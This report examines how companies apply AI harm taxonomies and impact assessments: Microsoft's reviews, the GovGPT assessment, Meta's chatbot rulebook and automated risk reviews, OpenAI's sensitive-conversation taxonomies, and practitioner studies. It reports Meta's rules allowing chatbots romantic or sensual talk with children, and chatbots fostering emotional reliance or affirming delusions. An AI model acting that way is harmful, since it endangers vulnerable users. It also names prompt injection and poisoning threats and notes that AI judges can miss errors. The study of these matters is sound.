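Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that still describes Aether's role, explains how employees escalate a case. An employee submits it through a central tool, which sends it to a local "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague with extra training. The champion investigates with the Office of Responsible AI and checks whether past cases provide an answer. If they don't, or if the case needs more expertise, it goes to Aether's working group on sensitive uses, which can pass it to the full committee. Senior leadership decides on novel, high-impact cases.

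The page illustrates this with a law enforcement agency that wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. The working group decided on each use separately. It rejected the use at traffic stops because the technology was too immature to prevent harm from its mistakes, and the agency dropped the idea. It allowed a trial version in the prisons on condition that humans kept control, staff received training, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending the system. The champion assessed the risks with Microsoft staff and the agency, which was the customer. The page mentions no contact with drivers or prisoners.

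This case is good evidence that a review can stop a use or attach conditions to it, though Microsoft chose the example. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft similarly refused a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition through body and dashboard cameras. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes the Office of Responsible AI as giving guidance on Sensitive Uses, but doesn't specify who makes the final decision if a product team disagrees.

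### Release criteria and what happens when a product misses them

The team can start development once the form is approved. Before release, it also needs what the 2022 Standard calls Responsible Release Criteria, the results a system should achieve on chosen measures. The pharmacy team might decide that at least 999 of every 1,000 questions about doses must reach a pharmacist. It would then write a test plan, run the test and document the result. The Standard doesn't set the number, so a hurried team could choose a much lower target than a cautious one.

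Missing a target doesn't automatically stop a release. Under the goal on human oversight, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". Under the goal on reliability, it must reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. The pharmacy team could respond to a bad test result by listing dose questions as an unsupported use and telling the pharmacy chain. This might satisfy the rule, but a parent with a feverish child is unlikely to read the chain's documentation.

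Sensitive Uses require extra evaluation. If a system fails it, the Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed.

### The 2026 Standard and its reviews

Microsoft's redesigned Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI technology the company builds and a new Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft provides to its employees or the public. The Developer Chapter distinguishes between models, platform services (tools that others build on) and finished applications.

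Microsoft's core requirements apply to every technology in a given category, such as applications. The first is to "know" the technology by determining whether its capabilities or uses call for further assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as highly capable models, agents, or the emotionally sensitive conversations that the Sensitive Interactions Policy covers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) presents this division as a way to update the specific rules when capabilities or risks change. A pharmacy chatbot would have to meet the core requirements for applications, and might also have to meet scenario requirements if it began to remember customers and discuss their worries with them.

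Under the Deployer Chapter, teams estimate the likelihood and impact of the risks they identify, choose mitigations, and document the remaining risk and their reasons for proceeding. These additions to the 2022 harms table are useful because they let a later reader see what a team knew when it decided to proceed.

Teams now do much of the paperwork in software. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's IT division, describes a mandatory tool with two stages. During design, engineers register the system and name the champion who will review it. Certain answers, such as a plan to publish the product outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Before launch, engineers complete a much longer release assessment, which covers data, potential harms and mitigations. Specialists in areas such as responsible AI, security and privacy review sensitive and generative systems.

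These reviews account for the year's totals of more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. Microsoft has received over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, so nearly a quarter arrived in that year. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were products built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences.

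These figures count reviews and don't show how many products Microsoft changed, delayed or stopped as a result. It is also unclear what each review involved, because the report describes the 2,500 cases both as pre-release reviews and as submissions "to receive guidance". A total of 450 could include many difficult decisions or mostly routine approvals. The report doesn't give figures for refusals, conditions or withdrawn proposals, which would be more informative.

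### A false answer as a design problem

Microsoft links harms to action in at least three other ways: interface design, automated tests, and tasks for engineers. A false answer, such as the wrong dose, takes a quite different form in each.

Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a page for product teams, lists six categories: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, inappropriate or unsafe, non-transparent, and overreliance. It is separate from the similarly named companion to the harms modeling guide. The wrong dose fits easily under "inaccurate", which covers anything factually wrong, whether or not someone meant to deceive.

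Each category comes with measures that a designer can put on the screen. For inaccurate output, these are a standard disclaimer that AI-generated content may be incorrect, links to sources, and "friction points" that prompt users to check before acting. The pharmacy chatbot could link to the medicine's official leaflet and make the parent confirm the child's weight before showing a dose. But these measures do not correct a wrong dose. They rely on the parent to notice it, and a tired parent may miss it.

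The overreliance category deals with this problem and has the page's strictest rule. Microsoft scores designs against its responsible AI principles, and a design that scores 0 or 1 for preventing overreliance fails regardless of its other scores. The page lists no such rule for inaccuracy itself.

### A false answer as a test

To test for a harm, a team needs to define it precisely enough to count instances of it. Microsoft's 2026 report describes an internal framework that turns the definition of a risk into a measurement. With policy and subject experts involved, the software systematically breaks down the risk, generates questions designed to provoke it, labels the answers and calculates the results. A related open-source tool, ASSERT, lets outside developers turn a written description of how a system should behave into tests they can run.

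The pharmacy team might define a false answer as any dose outside the range on the approved label for the child's age and weight. The software would then generate questions in which parents misspell the medicine, give the weight in pounds or mention a second medicine. If 12 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the error rate would be 1.2%, which the team could compare with its release criterion. Even with no errors in 300 randomly chosen questions, the true error rate could be about 1%.

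The definition can also miss the harm. A common measure for false information is groundedness, which Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* defines as factual alignment with the source data. An answer copied accurately from an outdated leaflet would count as grounded even though it was wrong. The grading may be faulty too. Microsoft's researchers found that common methods, including having one AI system judge another's output, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. If the judge makes the same error about a dose as the chatbot, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

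Tests can nonetheless directly affect a product. The team behind Ask Microsoft, a chatbot on the company's websites, runs automated tests for groundedness and safety and halts deployment if the results fall short. While testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, staff noticed that it might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive before release and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. The report doesn't say how many harmless pictures the filter blocked.

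Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions, is the closest real case to the pharmacy chatbot. Its reviewers identified two related risks: answers without a credible source, and answers that missed something important because the user hadn't mentioned it. Someone with calf pain, for example, might leave out a recent long-haul flight. The team addressed the first risk by adopting a published framework for judging credibility and adding information cards by Harvard Health on more than 500 conditions and treatments. It addressed the second by designing the service to ask follow-up questions. Members of the public evaluated the service, as did over 250 clinicians from more than two dozen countries. But Microsoft's account doesn't include error rates from before or after these changes, so readers can't tell how much the changes helped.

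### A false answer as a work item

Engineers usually work from a backlog, a list of pending tasks, and a harm that never reaches it may stay in the assessment document. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, an open plan for software projects, connects the assessment to the backlog. The team gives each threat an ID and rates its likelihood and impact. It then links the threat to controls that prevent, detect or respond to it, and to evidence that the controls work. If controls or evidence are missing, the team creates a task with an effort estimate, concrete steps and completion criteria.

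For the pharmacy chatbot, the task could be to send every question about doses to a pharmacist. It would be complete when all 500 questions in a test set, including those asked at night, reached a pharmacist. This is much more specific than an "initial idea" in the 2022 harms table, and a manager can check whether anyone has done it.

The wrong dose has trouble getting into the system, though. The template has seven threat categories:

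- data poisoning
- model evasion
- prompt injection
- output manipulation
- bias amplification
- privacy leakage
- misuse escalation

None of the numbered threats covers a model that simply gets something wrong. "Output manipulation" sounds close but refers to someone or something altering an answer after the model has produced it. The team could record the overdose in a separate table of effects on stakeholders and create a task with "N/A" in place of a threat number. But the tables of controls and evidence are organised by threat number, so the team could easily lose track of the harm.

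The final score has a similar weakness, because high marks for some qualities can make up for a low mark on another. Reviewers award one to five points for each of five qualities: clear scope, identification of risks, adequate controls, sufficient evidence, and planning of future work. A total of 20 or more means "Approved". An assessment with one point for evidence and five for everything else would total 21 and pass. The designers' automatic fail for overreliance avoids this problem.

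### Comparison with NIST's framework

Microsoft organises its 2026 requirements under NIST's headings of map, measure and manage, and the open template has a table for comparing a project with NIST's framework. The main difference is that organisations can choose among NIST's voluntary actions, while Microsoft's 2022 Standard is compulsory for its teams and requires a fixed form, named reviewers and approval before development. Both let the people building the system set the acceptable error rate.

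The 2022 Impact Assessment Template has no field for the unmeasured risks that NIST wants documented, but a team using the open template can mark a control as "Unverified". The 2022 harms table also has no column for scale or duration, two of the factors in Anthropic's framework.

### Where users' views enter

Most of Microsoft's 2022 Standard consists of requirements followed by optional recommendations. Almost all the provisions on talking to affected people before release are recommendations. For example, to understand how a system might treat some groups worse, Microsoft recommends working with members of those groups, possibly through a "Community Jury", but only requires teams to identify the groups, evaluate the system and document the results.

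| Step or document | How users' views can enter | Can the team rely on its own judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Focus groups and surveys are acceptable evidence | Yes; marketing reports and usage data also count |
| Stakeholders, benefits and harms | No field for views | Yes, by brainstorming |
| Fairness | Work with affected groups is a recommendation | Yes |
| Human oversight | Tests of whether the people in charge can intervene under realistic conditions | Only partly; the team chooses the method but must run the tests |
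| Sensitive Use review | The customer took part in the police example | Reviewers and managers decide |
| Monitoring after release | Channels for customers and the public are compulsory | No, but people must come forward |
| *Types of AI harm* | A feedback menu with options such as "Output wasn't factual" | Yes, for the choice of categories |
| *RAI Assessment Template* | No field for views | Yes |

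The tests of human oversight are probably the strongest requirement before release, but they measure whether people can operate the controls, not whether they want the product or think its risks are acceptable. The compulsory feedback channels open after release, when the parent may already have given the wrong dose.

Teams can do more than the forms require. Before releasing Copilot Health, Microsoft asked people from different socio-economic backgrounds for feedback on their expectations of the product and their safety concerns. It then limited the first release to selected adults in the United States, consistent with the group that took part in the research. The report doesn't describe the feedback or any other changes Microsoft made in response.

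## What completed assessments and internal rules reveal

Few completed assessments and internal rulebooks are public. The most detailed ones became public because a New Zealander filed an information request, journalists obtained Meta's internal documents, a US state sued Meta, and OpenAI chose to describe its own work. They are a poor sample of ordinary practice, because leaks and lawsuits tend to follow trouble and companies can omit problems when they describe their own work.

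### GovGPT, a completed impact assessment

GovGPT was a chatbot that answered small businesses' questions using text from government websites. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, built it in 2024 with Microsoft and the Whāriki Māori Business Network. The work took less than two months and under a hundred hours of staff time, according to Interest.co.nz's *Callaghan Innovation and Whāriki Māori Business Network develop GovGPT AI chatbot pilot*. *GovGPT Lightweight Solution Design* (Atkinson, 2024) lists "Do it well, do it fast, do it cheap" among the project's objectives.

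In *GovGPT Project*, Lensen asked the responsible minister for the chatbot's design and risk documents on September 11, 2024, the day the team planned to demonstrate it at a conference. A month later, Callaghan Innovation, a public agency, released five documents, some with passages removed, and explained its decisions in *Official Information Act 1982 request for information related to the GovGPT project* (2024). One of the five was an impact assessment the agency had completed on Microsoft's 2022 template. It is evidence of how one team used the form, not of how Microsoft's own teams use it.

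Whitman, Atkinson and Garland's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* lists a single intended use, which was to let anyone in New Zealand ask questions and get answers from government websites. But the websites included were mostly limited to material for small businesses. A tenant asking about housing support would have counted as an intended user, although the chatbot probably had no source for an answer.

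The harms table should bring together every harm in the form, but it has only one entry, "Outputs containing biased information". The planned mitigation was to adjust the chatbot's instructions over time and eventually to improve the websites, which other agencies ran. The entry doesn't specify what kind of bias the team expected, whom it might hurt or how anyone would notice it.

The authors had identified other harms earlier in the form but didn't carry them over. They expected that the chatbot might give incorrect or conflicting information, especially in reply to new or complex requests, and that people might trick it into producing false material and share the result to defame someone. To address wrong answers, they relied on a pop-up with terms and conditions and expected users to check everything against the source. They listed giving advice as an unsupported use. Under this approach,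 a shopkeeper who lost a grant because of a wrong answer would be considered to have been warned and responsible for checking it.

The team did more to prevent false answers than the harms table suggests. According to Atkinson, the chatbot drew its answers from selected websites, cited them, and ran with randomness set very low. But he was too confident when he wrote that the restriction "ensures that we won't see false information presented as fact". A model can still misread a correct page or combine two pages wrongly, so the assessment he co-wrote was more realistic than his design document.

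Several entries conflict with other parts of the same form:

| Part of the form | What the team entered | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Moderate | The template's example of a complex task is writing prose in response to prompts, which is what GovGPT did |
| Complexity of the setting | Simple, the option for static settings with limited inputs | Any member of the public could type any question, in many languages |
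| Goal on informing decisions | Does not apply | The team had already written that people might act on the answers, with effects on their families and businesses |
| Goal on disclosing AI | Applies | The team had earlier entered "N/A" because the use of AI was obvious |
| Quality of service | No difference between groups, "where possible" | The team had noted that languages with fewer speakers or less data worked less well |
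| Sensitive uses | "No" to all three triggers | A ready-made question on the landing page was about the benefits a business owner could get |

The last conflict matters most, because at Microsoft a "yes" would have led to further review. A chatbot that directs people to government support could plausibly affect their access to benefits by leaving out a scheme or describing it wrongly. The GovGPT team probably reasoned that the chatbot only provided information and never advice, but many users wouldn't notice that legal distinction.

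The form also looks unfinished. The entry for available languages still contains the placeholder "[INSERT]", and the date of the last update and the sign-off table are blank. The reviewers, the agency's head of AI and a senior lawyer, may have approved a different copy, but the released one doesn't record their approval. The form also lists features that already worked, so the team wrote at least part of the assessment after building had begun. Microsoft requires its own teams to get approval before they start building.

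Callaghan Innovation withheld the table of stakeholders and the benefits and harms for each, which would be the most useful part here. Its legal ground was that releasing the table could discourage the "free and frank expression of opinions" among officials. The separate harms table mentions only bias, so either the stakeholder table contained little, or it listed specific, carefully considered harms that the team didn't copy across.

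The visible parts show whom the team had in mind. The fairness entries mention people who don't speak English, people with learning and other disabilities, Indigenous and underrepresented groups, and gender and sexual minorities. Another list of stakeholders, under data requirements, includes the agencies whose websites the chatbot used, Callaghan's executives, its board and the minister, but no business owners.

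No visible entry is based on a conversation with a user. The closest is the work with Whāriki, which advised on sources and Māori culture and supplied questions its customers had asked. Those customers had wanted help with their businesses, and nobody had asked them what they thought of a chatbot. Specialists inside the agency commented on the chatbot's instructions. Callaghan Innovation also invited feedback from people at the September conference, and the public could try the pilot from October 16, according to Callaghan Innovation's *GovGPT pilot available publicly for testing and validation* (2024). By then the agency had released the assessment.

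To protect users' privacy, the team didn't store their questions, so it couldn't go back through conversations to find wrong answers. It relied instead on general usage statistics and comments people volunteered. Interest.co.nz's *Launched in September last year, the Government's AI chatbot for business, GovGPT* reported that the pilot closed after a few months, and officials said they had always intended it to be short. That may excuse some of the gaps, but it also makes a hurried three-month pilot a weak guide to how a large company would assess a permanent product.

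### Meta's rules for acceptable replies

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" was a rulebook rather than an impact assessment. Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Reuters revealed the document in August 2025, in a report that also appeared on Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

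The rulebook relied heavily on examples. An entry could give a user's request, followed by possible replies or pictures labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If someone asked for a sexualised picture of a famous singer, for instance, an innocent picture of her was acceptable, but the picture the user presumably wanted was not. Images of people punching or kicking an adult were acceptable, while death and gore were unacceptable.

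This format is practical for a contractor who judges many replies, because comparing a reply with a sample is easier than interpreting a word like "inappropriate". But each sample has a lot of influence, and a badly chosen one can teach the contractor, and through the contractor the model, that a harmful reply is acceptable. The rulebook set only a minimum standard, since it described acceptable outputs as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

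Meta's rules had some wide exceptions. They banned hate speech but allowed the chatbot to write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race. The chatbot could produce false content if it stated that the content was untrue. It could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". A rule tied to such wording might not stop a chatbot from giving the wrong dose of fever medicine, because it can state that the usual dose is ten millilitres without saying "I recommend".

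The rules on children caused the outcry. They allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to praise a child's attractiveness, but barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the revised document. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), a US senator wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that the company preserve its records and produce documents for Congress.

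Part of Meta's revised guidelines became public after Business Insider obtained the version its contractors were using. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reported that they still divided content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The new rules barred content that enables, encourages or endorses child sexual abuse (TechBriefly, 2025). They also barred advice about intimacy for minors, and romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one.

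Meta's explanation that the old passages were mistakes is hard to assess. Reviewers could have overlooked a few examples in 200 pages, or read them and agreed with them. The published extracts don't include drafts or comments that would show which happened.

### What the New Mexico court records add

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The lawsuit produced internal emails and messages that give a better view of the arguments behind Meta's chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the emails and messages about AI companions, which are chatbots designed for company and sometimes romance. Meta released its companions in early 2024.

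In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. The company's head of global safety agreed that staff should push to block this. In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's reported view that adults shouldn't use under-age characters for romance and that at least younger teenagers shouldn't have sexually explicit conversations. But according to notes from a meeting that month, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

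These messages are second-hand evidence on the most important point, since the filing contained nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. The state also chose which messages to file. Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking" and argued that even this selection showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. The February message partly supports that argument.

Still, the messages show that staff had noticed the risk to minors before or around the time of release and had proposed specific mitigations, so a longer harm taxonomy would probably not have changed much. The disagreement was about how much restriction the company would accept, and people senior to the safety staff decided it. The blank assessment forms described earlier mostly help a team find harms, and do little when a manager has heard about a harm and prefers to go ahead.

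Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, cited internal tests of Meta's chatbots. In the worst result, the chatbots broke the company's content policies 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes the product as unreleased. If so, the tests may have caught the fault before any child encountered it.

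In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. In March a jury found the company liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million (Fortune, 2026). The case covered the safety and design of Meta's platforms generally, so the verdict isn't a finding about the chatbot rules.

### Automating Meta's risk reviews

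While these rules were in force, Meta was changing who reviewed its products. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met them.

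People would still review some projects, for example where the risks were new or the team wanted more feedback. But human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to have one. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. But the documents NPR saw showed Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

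A Meta official named Sherman later told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He said automation was meant for questions that didn't need "nuanced discussion", and that a person would handle anything the system flagged or didn't cover. This is compatible with Meta's first reply, because many decisions within a sensitive subject can be routine, such as whether a feature deletes data on schedule.

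Former employees disagreed about the likely result. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought AI could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for moving quickly, provided humans kept a check on it. Both were making predictions, and neither they nor Meta offered a comparison of how many harms the two systems caught.

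The GovGPT assessment suggests one way an instant decision could go wrong. It records "No" for all three questions about serious consequences. An automated reviewer that relied on those answers would have classed the chatbot as low-risk, while a person who read the whole form might have noticed the suggested question about benefits. Software could in principle catch the contradiction too, and might spot a leftover "[INSERT]" more reliably than a tired reviewer. How well it worked would depend on whether it examined the product itself or only the team's description.

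In October 2025 Meta cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation because technology could now handle routine work, according to Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, the company's compliance chief, Protti (2026), described AI as part of the core of Meta's risk review programme. AI now identifies legal requirements, fills in documents in advance and checks for problems during development. He presented this as faster, more accurate and more consistent.

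Prefilled documents will make future records harder to interpret. The gaps in the GovGPT form are informative because people left them. If software writes the first draft, a complete and fluent assessment may show only that nobody deleted the generated text.

### OpenAI's taxonomies for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the fullest public account of a harm taxonomy in use. It covers psychosis, mania and similar emergencies; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI uses "taxonomy" to mean a detailed guide that explains the features of a sensitive conversation and what ideal and undesired replies look like. Unlike Meta's leaked rules, which set a minimum, these guides also describe the reply the company would like.

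The emotional reliance taxonomy would cover the lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night. It distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. If he wrote that he preferred the chatbot to people, a desired reply would be friendly but encourage him to stay in touch with others. In OpenAI's example, the model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. If a user has a delusion, the model should take the fear seriously without confirming the belief.

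OpenAI uses the taxonomies in a five-step process. Staff map the possible harms, then measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts review the definitions and policies. Staff then train the model further and change the product, and finally measure again. Using the same definitions for training and scoring is efficient, but an error in a definition could pass through every step, because the model would learn the wrong reply and then score well for giving it.

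More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more tasks, such as writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the model's replies, or giving general guidance. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 replies from the new version of GPT-5 and earlier models.

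| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, new GPT-5 against the older GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Replies that met the taxonomy in automated tests, August GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

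All three measures show improvement, and it is reassuring that the clinicians' ratings improved as well as the automated scores, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the first two columns don't measure the same change. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, so those models naturally start with low scores.

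Agreement among the clinicians on whether a reply was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. A score of 97% for emotional reliance therefore means that the automated grader rated the replies as consistent with OpenAI's taxonomy, not that 97% of clinicians or users would approve of them.

Estimates from real use are even less certain because the conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% of heightened emotional attachment. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. Because serious conversations are so uncommon, a detector that catches most of them will also flag many harmless ones. OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially as its methods and taxonomies changed.

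According to the addendum, OpenAI had no standard tests for emotional reliance or for psychosis and mania when it released the August model. The 27% and 50% scores come from tests it ran afterwards. The company has since added tests for both areas to its standard safety tests for future models, which links the taxonomy to release more firmly than a policy statement would. It hasn't published the minimum score a model needs for release.

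Reducing one kind of harm didn't reduce all the others. In a test of short factual questions, the new model answered 44% correctly, down from 46%, and 52% falsely, up from 49%. These are small changes on a deliberately difficult test, and OpenAI didn't attribute them to the mental health work. They are still a reason to run the whole set of tests after a mitigation, not only the one it was meant to improve.

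In May 2026, OpenAI turned to risks that emerge gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can consult in a later conversation. Clinicians advised on when to create a note, how much history might be relevant and how long the model should consider it. In difficult tests with long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

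The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI presents them as a narrow tool for rare, serious risks. Emotional reliance also develops gradually, so it seems an obvious candidate for the same approach, but covering it would mean keeping notes on the private lives of people who are in no immediate danger.

Users have a smaller documented role than clinicians. OpenAI mentions using "user research" to measure risks, and in 2026 it found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. It doesn't describe asking people who had been suicidal, delusional or attached to a chatbot what a good reply would have been. Clinicians know a great deal about such people, but a patient might reasonably object to a reply that a psychiatrist had approved, for example because it sounded dismissive.

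## What practitioners say about using the lists and checklists

A completed form doesn't show why a team left a box empty or whether the form changed the product, so researchers have mostly studied these questions by asking the people who do the work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that companies now use responsible AI policies, checklists and tools far more than they did in 2019, but that practitioners still describe many of them as too abstract or a poor fit for the product they are building.

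### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025 in which researchers gathered evidence from people working in industry. Two of the studies date from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
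|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (questioning people about their work in its usual setting) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Some studies used more than one method. For example, 18 of those with workshops also included interviews.

Adoption is wider in later studies than in earlier ones. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, and they often discovered bias in their systems by chance. From 2023 on, participants more often described routine tests, specialised jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

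Most of these comparisons are between different people, though. A researcher in 2024 could recruit from RAI teams that hardly existed in 2019, so some of the apparent growth may come from who answered. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but such a change in attitudes is easier to achieve than a change in products.

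Complaints are at least as common as signs of progress. In more than 100 of the papers, researchers reported that the aids were too abstract for real development work. A survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that their organisations struggled to apply big technology companies' guidelines, largely because these didn't correspond to particular stages of the work. Most tools also focus on a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as what the system is for and which data to use.

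Chatbot builders also found it hard to use existing toolkits to assess false answers, emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone, because researchers had designed the standard fairness software for systems that sort things into categories.

Deng and colleagues warn that most of the 161 studies concern predictive systems or don't look at generative AI specifically, and that nobody knows how well the findings apply to generative AI. Findings about deadline and budget pressures probably apply, since those pressures don't depend on the type of model, but findings about particular tools are less likely to. Only nine papers included participants from Asia.

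### Limits of the interview evidence

The figure of "more than 100 papers" doesn't show how many practitioners made the complaint, because a paper can count toward the total whether one participant made it or all of them did. Interviewers also tend to ask about difficulties, which prompts participants to report them.

The participants are usually volunteers, and people who volunteer to talk about AI ethics for an hour probably care about it more than their colleagues do. An engineer who ignores the checklist has little reason to join. Researchers often find participants by snowball sampling, in which each participant recommends others, and this keeps the sample within a circle of acquaintances. Participants also describe their work from memory, without researchers observing it, and may recall the one project on which the team discussed every item properly.

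Five of the nine researchers who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research, and two of those five helped design a fairness checklist that Microsoft publishes. These ties are not a strong reason to doubt the review, since most of its findings are unflattering to technology companies, but outsiders might have asked different questions.

Interviews are good evidence of how a form helps or fails, because participants know the pressures they work under. They don't reliably show how often this happens, and they can't establish whether teams with a checklist build safer products. Researchers would need to observe teams or run experiments to find that out, and very few have.

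### A licence to raise concerns

For the best-known study of checklists, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues began by asking practitioners what they wanted from one. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, interviewing 14 people and then holding 27 workshops in two rounds. Participants stuck notes on a draft checklist, used coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or difficult, and commented on storyboards of teams using it.

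The resulting checklist has six stages, from imagining a system to revising it after launch. In *AI Fairness Checklist*, the version for product teams, Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn against considering each social group separately, because this can hide harms to people who belong to several groups at once.

Participants said fairness work at their companies depended on whoever happened to care. One described being an "annoying squeaky wheel", because no step in the process required anyone to speak up. Others worried that raising concerns would damage their careers, and one pointed out that senior staff who urged juniors to act ethically had much less to lose.

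Participants hoped that a checklist would make it easier to raise concerns. Suppose a junior tester wants to delay the launch of a pharmacy chatbot because it answers questions about doses. With a checklist, she can point to an unfinished item that the company requires, instead of relying on her own authority. One participant compared this to the "big red button" in software security, which people need to be able to press without their colleagues labelling them troublemakers.

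This hope had some precedent. One participant recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but that such problems stopped releases after the company introduced formal checks. Madaio and colleagues also cite research in hospitals, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns once surgeons began using checklists. The accessibility case is closer to AI work, but it is one person's recollection, and accessibility faults are usually easier to define than unfairness.

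The workshops took place before any team had tried the new checklist, so all this is evidence of what practitioners expected. Participants also predicted that the hardest items for teams would be asking a wide range of affected people for their views and monitoring fairness after release.

### Turning a general list into local work

Four years later, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how teams would adapt the same checklist. The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. The participants described a recent project, changed the checklist to suit it while thinking aloud, and sketched how their team would carry out the changes. Only three had used this checklist before, so the study again relies heavily on what people thought they would do.

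Teams would have to do extra work to adapt the checklist, adding the rules of their own field, such as US law on medical privacy, and removing items that didn't apply. Some participants wanted to attach the questions to an existing privacy review, because colleagues already had "review fatigue". Others wanted them in the software their team used to plan tasks, but many companies' proprietary tools made this difficult.

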